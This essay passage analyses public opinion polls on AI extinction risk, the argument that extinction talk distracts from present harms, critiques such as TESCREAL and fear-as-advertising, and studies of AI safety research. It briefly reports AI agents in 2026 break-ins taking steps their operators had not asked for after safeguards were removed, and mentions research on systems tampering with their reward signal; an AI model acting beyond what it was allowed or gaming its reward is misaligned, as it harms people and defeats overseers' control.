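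The national figures may also not show a political shift. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In August 2025, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI from YouGov's list of causes, by 18% to 12%. By the time liberals had become more worried, Trump was publicly dismissing the danger, and some people may have based their view of AI on their view of him.

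The word "concerned" makes the poll question ambiguous, as a commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out. One person might answer according to how probable extinction seems, and another according to how terrible it would be. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could honestly answer "very concerned" because extinction would be so terrible.

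Other pollsters asked about likelihood or risk, but their different wording produced very different results. In a poll by Yahoo and YouGov, whose sample Android Central (2025) describes, 53% thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. When the magazine The Argument asked registered voters whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, just over a quarter agreed (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Politico commissioned a poll from the London firm Public First that began five days after Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later.

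| Poll | People asked | Statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI poses at least a moderate risk of eventually destroying humanity | 63% |
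| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Politico's 63% consists of 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a "significant" risk and 26% who saw a "moderate" one. Without the last group, the figure is 37%. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that moderate, so the poll does not show that most Americans expect humanity to be destroyed. Quinnipiac's statement is even easier to agree with, because respondents need only believe that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% the year before might be due to the events of that summer, the softer wording, or both.

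Respondents in these polls did not simply repeat what AI companies told them. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction sincerely believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In YouGov's 2023 data, people who often used AI tools were more likely to be concerned that AI would end humanity than people who never used them (63% compared with 37%).

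Some of the organisations behind such figures campaign on the issue, including the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter. In October 2025 the institute published a survey in which half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The condition about safeguards makes it easy to agree, and significant harm falls well short of extinction. YouGov, Public First and Quinnipiac do not campaign on AI, though news organisations that commission polls also benefit from striking results. Despite its campaigning, the Observatory reported lower figures than most media polls because it chose a stricter test.

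### Why people who expect extinction rarely make it a priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. The magazine reported that a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two. Since 27% thought extinction was likely, only about 2% of voters thought so and also put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI was likely to cause extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter put it in their top two.

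There is little sign that the warnings of September 2026 did much to change this. The day before the November elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and the cost of living ranked well ahead of AI as voter concerns in a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

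*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. Most people avoid thinking about their own deaths, so a message that everyone will die makes them defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic. Finally, they respond better to information they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films supply some images of one, but they also make the danger look like fiction.

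In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure, and seldom as a separate political issue.

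They then tested which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Respondents therefore couldn't give every message a high mark, as they could on an ordinary rating scale. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

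Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral, because they want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. But they accept that AI could cause extinction and write that such warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail. Nobody in the test had to sign anything, and people who find a message compelling may still do nothing. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and saw no reason for political action. The test also can't show why the extinction messages did badly. Respondents may have been avoiding the thought of death or may have thought the messages were untrue.

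Coxon's post, ten months after the paper, showed that a warning of extinction can get enormous attention. The November polls suggest that such attention does not necessarily make an issue a political priority. The Argument's political data director, Lakshya Jain, thinks priorities could still change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. He compares this to abortion, where polls gave little idea of how much overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022.

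Voters could also rank extinction from AI low without any psychological bias, because their rankings partly reflect what they want politicians to deal with next. A person who expects AI to end humanity in fifty years, or who doubts that Congress could prevent it, has a sensible reason to rank the cost of rent higher.

### The distraction argument

If people give AI so little priority, warnings of extinction might use up the attention they do give it. *Nature* made this charge in an editorial in June 2023, the month after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The headline told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial. A week later, *The Washington Post* quoted critics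 who accused people worried about extinction of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, told a conference that same month that talk of existential threat was a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on problems already known, such as misinformation, biased data and loss of privacy.

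Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from statements like these. In their version, it has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; technology executives come to dominate debates about policy while arguing for self-regulation; companies steer public discussion towards future risks; and political leaders aim their bills at future AI.
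2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention away from anything.

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in policy debates, as they are in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies gained their influence by playing down risks rather than exaggerating them. Swoboda and colleagues also find little evidence that companies prefer to discuss the distant future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai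 called the results "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature, because a present failure was damaging the brand. Politicians have also addressed present harms. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes, and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

These examples weaken the argument but don't refute it. The first premise combines four effects, and a critic needs to show only one of them. Even if extinction talk only gave executives more influence over policy, that might be enough to delay rules on discrimination. The examples also show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but not whether they would have done more otherwise. Newsom might have signed stronger bills in a year without a fight over catastrophic risk, or that fight might have helped the deepfake bills pass by making them look moderate.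 One of the paper's writers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so his employer has a stake in the answer.

Much of the disagreement is about whether attention is a fixed quantity. Gebru's and Kaltheuner's complaints make most sense if it is, because time given to superintelligence is then unavailable for privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it need not be, since rules for current systems may also lower the risk from future ones. They concede that some choices compete. Someone worried about bias would spend money on removing prejudice from training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

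### What people thought after reading about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one form of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced by gender and political views, but they were not random samples of either country.

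Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data. This prevents researchers from finding a pattern in the results and then presenting it as one they had expected. The 69 registered hypotheses included, for each experiment, the distraction hypothesis that reading about existential risk would lower people's concern about present harms.

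Hoes and Gilardi divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, to keep the quality and sensationalism of the writing consistent across groups.

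Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

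The table shows how ratings changed after people read the extinction headlines. The *P* value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Testing 69 hypotheses at that level would produce three or four false positives on average if every effect were zero, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

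| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
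| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven changes in ratings of present harms were increases, whereas distraction should have lowered those ratings. Most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. The one clear result, from the first experiment, suggests that reading about extinction also made people slightly more worried about present harms.

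The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. On its own it would be fair evidence of distraction, but the third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which allows for a drop of at most about 0.2 points. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences in design may have contributed. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, whereas the Americans in the third rated all of them.

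Whatever they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. That is odd if they were thinking of literal extinction, which would be far worse than biased hiring or widespread false news. Perhaps they found extinction too remote to judge, or were thinking of lesser disasters.

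Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". Polls suggest the same. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 16% of Americans were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes. Another YouGov survey, about technology in general, found that 84% were concerned about misinformation and 41% about human extinction. Even in September 2026, after weeks of news about AI agents escaping control, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Most people worry about both to some extent. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people.

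Both kinds of worry also grew between March and June 2025. The share of Americans concerned about extinction rose by six points, while the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face conversations each rose by five. Something else, such as a more negative view of AI in general, may have driven all of these increases, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern and that worrying about extinction leaves less for other risks.

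### Beyond a single reading

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is a little stronger than their evidence. In the text they report no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes told the university that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Their participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. Someone who reads about extinction every day for months might become more frightened, or might get bored and stop reading about AI. The experiments took place two years before the warnings of September 2026 and cannot show how weeks of such news affect people.

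They also compared people who read extra stories about extinction with people who read none. But an editor with a limited front page may run a story about extinction instead of one about discrimination. Readers would then lose information about present harms even if the extinction story left their attitudes unchanged. A better test of this effect would compare the group that read about extinction with the group that read about present harms. The 27-country study of news from 2022 to 2024 gives some reassurance, because societal and legal harms received far more coverage than existential risks, although nobody knows what editors would have printed if Hinton and Musk had stayed silent.

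The critics of 2023 were also talking about governments, and an experiment on ordinary citizens provides little evidence about those. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public gives an issue low priority, politicians, officials and lobbyists largely decide the policy. AI is such an issue. If talk of extinction distracted a few dozen legislators and their advisers, it might not make much difference that everyone else was still as worried about AI's other risks.

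It is unclear whether talk of extinction displaced other worries in governments. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the Bletchley summit concentrated on extreme risks but consider that normal for an international meeting, much as climate summits deal more with global warming than with local air pollution. Britain's AI institute later dropped bias from its remit, which looks like the displacement that critics feared. But ministers were moving away from the language of extinction at the time, so other political motives may explain the choice better. Surveys of officials could help. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, but comparing the two years cannot separate the effect of extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT, because both reached officials at about the same time.

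There is even less evidence about money. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding and that Google searches on the subject held steady or grew. They give no amounts. Continued funding would rule out a collapse, but AI ethics could still be receiving a smaller share of the total. Suppose donors gave $10 million to work on present harms and $10 million to work on extinction, and later gave $12 million and $28 million. Funding for present harms would have risen by $2 million but fallen from half of the total to 30%. Work on extinction would have drawn money away from present harms only if donors would otherwise have given more to present harms, and some might not have given the extra money to AI causes at all.

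## The charge that the framing distorts the field

Talk of extinction could give people a false picture of AI even if it doesn't reduce their other worries. Critics say it does so by making AGI look like the obvious thing for researchers to build, spreading the ideology of a small group, advertising AI companies' products, and presenting machines as actors while hiding the people who make the decisions. Ideology and advertising are rival explanations of why AI companies warn about their own technology, so a critic who makes both charges has to say which motive matters more.

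### AGI as the natural goal of AI research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, argues that researchers have made AGI their guiding goal without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. The paper is more about this goal than about the danger of AGI, but it argues that because "intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for almost anything, interested parties can attach "utopian or dystopian characteristics" to AGI to support their demands for power and resources. Someone who warns that AGI could kill everyone also implies that AGI is coming and that AI research leads to it.

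"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" names six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. People who use the same term assume that they share a goal. Vague goals lead to bad experiments, because nobody has said what result would count against a claim. Researchers treat the choice of which abilities count as intelligence as a technical question, although the answer depends on which abilities people value. Incentives or luck can favour a goal that has little merit. Developers can rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for. The people who set the goal leave out most of the disciplines and communities it would affect. One of the paper's examples is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would be deemed to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

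The evidence for these traps is mostly examples from earlier research. Some of the traps, such as chasing high benchmark scores, also occur in work that has nothing to do with AGI, so the examples don't show how much harm the goal itself does. Blili-Hamelin's group accepts that better definitions might avoid some of the traps, and credits Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI with avoiding at least one. The group would still drop AGI as a goal, because AGI appeals as a single vision for the whole field, and they want many specific goals. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". Few would object to that goal, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as about what AGI means.

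Progress since 2025 has weakened one part of the critics' case. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra now do research-level mathematics, so the pursuit of generality has at least produced systems that can do difficult, specific work. This does not show that AGI is the right goal, since companies might have done more good by spending the same money on narrower systems for, say, medicine.

The charge fits some warnings of extinction better than others, depending on the remedy proposed. Altman warned about superhuman machines in 2015 and then used the danger as a reason to build them carefully, which helped make AGI a respectable aim. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and nobody who accepts their argument would regard building one as the natural goal of research. The charge applies more to the economic framing, in which AGI cures diseases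 and makes everyone richer, than to their warning.

### The ideology of a narrow group

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the best-known version of the second charge in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and longtermists regard improving the distant future as a key moral priority. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

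*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, that the other movements descend or borrow from it, and that many people belong to several of them. In this account, members expect technology to bring either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres also find a preoccupation with IQ and other discriminatory attitudes, which they trace to eugenics. They regard the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin, and argue that talk of existential risk lets a company call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products. Their engineering objection, which does not depend on the history, is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list the conditions under which it has to work.

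The early funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports the claim about shared members and money. The label explains much less well who fears extinction. Jaiswal's list of billionaires in the bundle includes both Tallinn, who has donated to work on existential risk since 2010, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who rejects the fear altogether. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning, Andreessen considers the fear religious speculation that nobody could disprove, and thinks it contradicts itself by imagining a machine clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could send it off course. Torres has written that the people who want to speed AI up and the effective altruists who fear it have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That might explain why both groups want AGI, but it doesn't explain why only one expects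 it to kill everyone.

The label is also easy to apply too broadly. In May 2023, after Bengio wrote about rogue AI and cited Bostrom, Gebru wrote that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). If that is enough to warrant the label, it no longer separates people who hold an ideology from people who found one argument persuasive. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the bundle as a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and questions whether naming it is informative.

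The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The objection is sound on the question of truth. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical measure of correlation, and researchers who document racial bias in software routinely use it. The fear of powerful machines also has other sources. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more efficient machines would bring the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" nearer.

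An idea's origin can still affect which questions get funded. Suppose a project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If a donor counts only the eight billion people alive now, the project saves 8,000 lives on average. If a longtermist donor also counts a trillion people who might live later, it saves about a million. The two donors could agree about the size of the risk, but only the longtermist would choose this project over one that was certain to save 10,000 people from malaria. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the arguments for that risk are weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better causes to support.

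*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how a community with these priorities sustains itself. It studies the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. It illustrates how these fit together with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in their free time. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued.

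When the same people write the forecasts, judge the prizes and hire the winners, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working outside academia, these researchers avoided its drawbacks but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from reviewers who don't share the starting assumptions. Others see blind spots in a group made up mainly of well-off, highly educated white men. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records this complaint and the reply that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

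### What AI safety researchers study

The available counts show that papers on AI safety are not mostly about extinction. They ought to be if fear of extinction steered the research as strongly as this charge suggests. However, it is hard to decide which papers belong to the field and should be counted.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of academic papers on 1 November 2023, added others by following citations, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as training an image classifier on mislabeled examples. Papers that directly discussed existential risk fell into the smallest group, "undesirable behavior", which also included work on systems that tamper with their own reward signal.

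The review's method favoured this result. One search term was "robust", which brought in much ordinary engineering that few people would call AI safety. The review also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who worry about extinction often publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. Their review shows that much peer-reviewed work on making AI safe has little to do with extinction, but it is weaker evidence about the people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

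*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a larger study by the same two researchers, corrected part of this. They compared 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, with 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Words for catastrophic risk and attempts to imagine the world after AGI appeared only in the safety papers. But safety researchers mostly wrote about the technical behaviour of models, such as how they withstand deliberate attacks. Ethics researchers wrote more about bias, injustice and facial recognition.

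A count of papers by topic can miss the motives behind them. Someone who fears extinction may spend years on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and never mention extinction in print. The 2025 review put work on systems whose goals differ from people's preferences under "lack of control enforcement", although such a difference in goals is one of the premises of the argument for existential risk. Fear of extinction therefore probably influences more research than the number of papers that mention it suggests. Conversely, a technique developed to control a superintelligence may be useful today for stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb.

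Even within alignment research, some areas seldom use worst-case evaluation, which tests a system under the most unfavourable conditions. A bibliometric check in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found none in its samples of papers on interpretability and on training models with human feedback.

The answer also depends on what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They note that it conflicts with how many safety researchers talk, since they often focus on catastrophes from future systems. Under the simple definition, research on bias is safety research, and work on extinction makes up an even smaller share of the field.

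AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but not enormous, and 51% of researchers in the network had published work that used terms from both fields, so "two camps" is a poor description of many of them.

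The 2026 study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how the papers treat the other field:

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Reject the other field's framing | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Place both sets of concerns side by side | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Combine the two in one piece of research | 1.19% | 2.14% |

The two researchers classify the remaining 95.4% of papers as "disengagement" and describe this as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions. That description is too harsh for most of these papers. A paper on mislabelled images, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial injustice or existential risk. The small percentages are also approximate, because a language model assigned the scores and the researchers' judgements at first agreed with it only moderately.

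These studies support one part of the charge fairly well. A newcomer who learns that AI safety is about preventing extinction is misinformed about most of the work. In their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh feared that this impression would keep out researchers with other interests, and that people who reject predictions of doom would also reject safety measures. Some governments removed "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025, which is consistent with the second fear, though they also had other reasons.

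### Fear as advertising

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. He expected lobbyists to use that fear to obtain licensing rules. Such rules can protect big companies because much of the cost is the same for everyone. A $10 million licence would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would bankrupt most start-ups.

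Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October 2026, is concerned more with prestige than with regulation. He argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people can't understand. If a technology is dangerous because its makers are geniuses, each warning about it also flatters them. He complains that journalists reported Coxon's and Hubinger's claims while barely questioning where they came from. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton said on the programme that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

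Coxon's finances give little support to the idea that he was advertising. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wants would probably make them worth less.

The lobbying record contradicts the simplest version of Ng's claim, since AI companies have mostly opposed rules that would burden their industry. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared nearly all start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after asking for changes. In 2025 Brockman and Andreessen's investment firm helped finance a political fund of more than $100 million that set out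 to defeat candidates who favoured strict AI regulation.

A subtler version of the charge remains plausible. A company can fight a strict state law while asking for a mild national one, and politicians may be more willing to listen to it because they believe its technology is momentous. OpenAI gave the lack of a national approach as one of its reasons for opposing SB 1047. This version would be less plausible if there were evidence that a company had supported rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors.

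The dates count against Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story. Wiener, Good and Gubrud warned about intelligent machines before any of today's AI companies existed, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* a year before OpenAI's founding. Hawking had no AI product to sell. Ball himself mentions Bostrom and Hawking, and writes that the industry capitalised on "a long cultural history" of stories about intelligent machines. The claim that companies amplified an old fear is easier to defend than the claim that they invented it. Independent critics have interests too, since campaigning groups need donations and authors want to sell books, but those interests don't depend on making AI products look powerful.

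The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks money doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI keep developing their most dangerous kind of system. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that they could stop with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He guesses that they continue because many of their leaders and staff believe superintelligence will save or destroy the world. On this point he agrees with Gebru and Torres rather than Ng. However, he gives no revenue figures, and the companies might disagree with him about which systems will be profitable in a few years.

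An executive can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from the impression that it is powerful, so sincerity does not settle the matter either way. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but they are little help in judging whether his former employer benefited from it.

### Machines as actors

The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argue, in Anthis and colleagues' summary, that an AI system includes the people who design and run it as well as the software, and that debates about risk can confuse the machine's autonomy with the human autonomy that causes the harm. A program is autonomous in the sense that it runs without step-by-step instructions, while people are autonomous in the stronger sense that they can choose their aims and answer for them. For example, "the algorithm refused her a loan" leaves out the bank she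 could complain to, while "the bank refused her a loan on the advice of software it had bought" describes the same event and includes it.

Gebru told TIME that the popular picture of a sentient machine running without people is "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". The industry relies on poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, and the picture of a machine that teaches itself omits them.

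Newport applies this way of thinking to the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Each agent was an ordinary program that repeatedly prompted a language model for the next step and carried out the answer. People gave these agents hacking tools, removed the safeguards that would have made the model refuse, put few limits on what the program could carry out, and let it run for days without supervision. Millions of programmers use agents that are not set up this way, and Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records from coding agents that found no high-severity incidents. He argues that "AI is getting out of control" is the wrong description and that the remedy is to stop building this particular kind of agent.

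This criticism usefully corrects many headlines, but it weakens the argument for existential risk less. In that argument, developers decide to build a system before they know how to give it the right goals, and the system may then do things that nobody chose. Engineers are responsible if their bridge collapses, but it is still worth knowing that it could collapse without anyone wanting it to. The agents in the break-ins took steps that their operators had not asked for, so a description that mentioned only the operators' choices would also be incomplete.

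Wording can nevertheless affect which remedies people consider. "AI could kill us all" mentions no company, and a reader may conclude that nothing can be done except hope that the machines are benign. "Three companies are building systems they do not know how to control" carries much the same warning but suggests that a remedy could start with those companies.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor put human choices at the centre because they think people decide how much access and authority an AI system gets. Despite that title, both consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, as they write with Rishi Bommasani in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). The three take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's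 performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also argue that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

The three still reject the extinction framing, but they want substantial reforms of institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Their remaining disagreement with someone like Carlsmith is largely about whether institutions could keep their authority over AI systems much more capable than the people in those institutions. How organisations adopt today's AI is only indirect evidence on that question.

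### The complaint that public accounts understate the danger

Many researchers who worry about extinction think that public descriptions of AI are too mild. Bristow and colleagues collected their complaints. The researchers say that critics dismiss the idea of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and often mock it, calling language models "spicy autocorrect" or the fear of extinction a fetish. Some compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They also object that people who raise the subject in good faith suffer socially and professionally.

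Some evidence suggests that institutions soften their warnings about existential risk. For years, OpenAI's public statements were milder than its founders' private fears, and the Bletchley declaration referred to catastrophe without mentioning extinction. Coxon wrote that executives express more fear in private than they do to the press. Marks's remark that more senior employees of AI companies tend to be more worried also supports this, though people who believe that AI will change everything may be more likely to stay and win promotion.

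Whether the public hears too little depends on the size of the danger. On a rough calculation, the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 implies about 30 million expected deaths, or some 400,000 a year. The AI experts' median of 3% implies about 240 million, or more than three million a year. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, so by this measure AI deserves about a third as much concern as road safety on the lower estimate and nearly three times as much on the higher one. Longtermists would say that both figures are far too low because they leave out everyone who would never be born. Others would refuse to base any priority on a probability that nobody can check.

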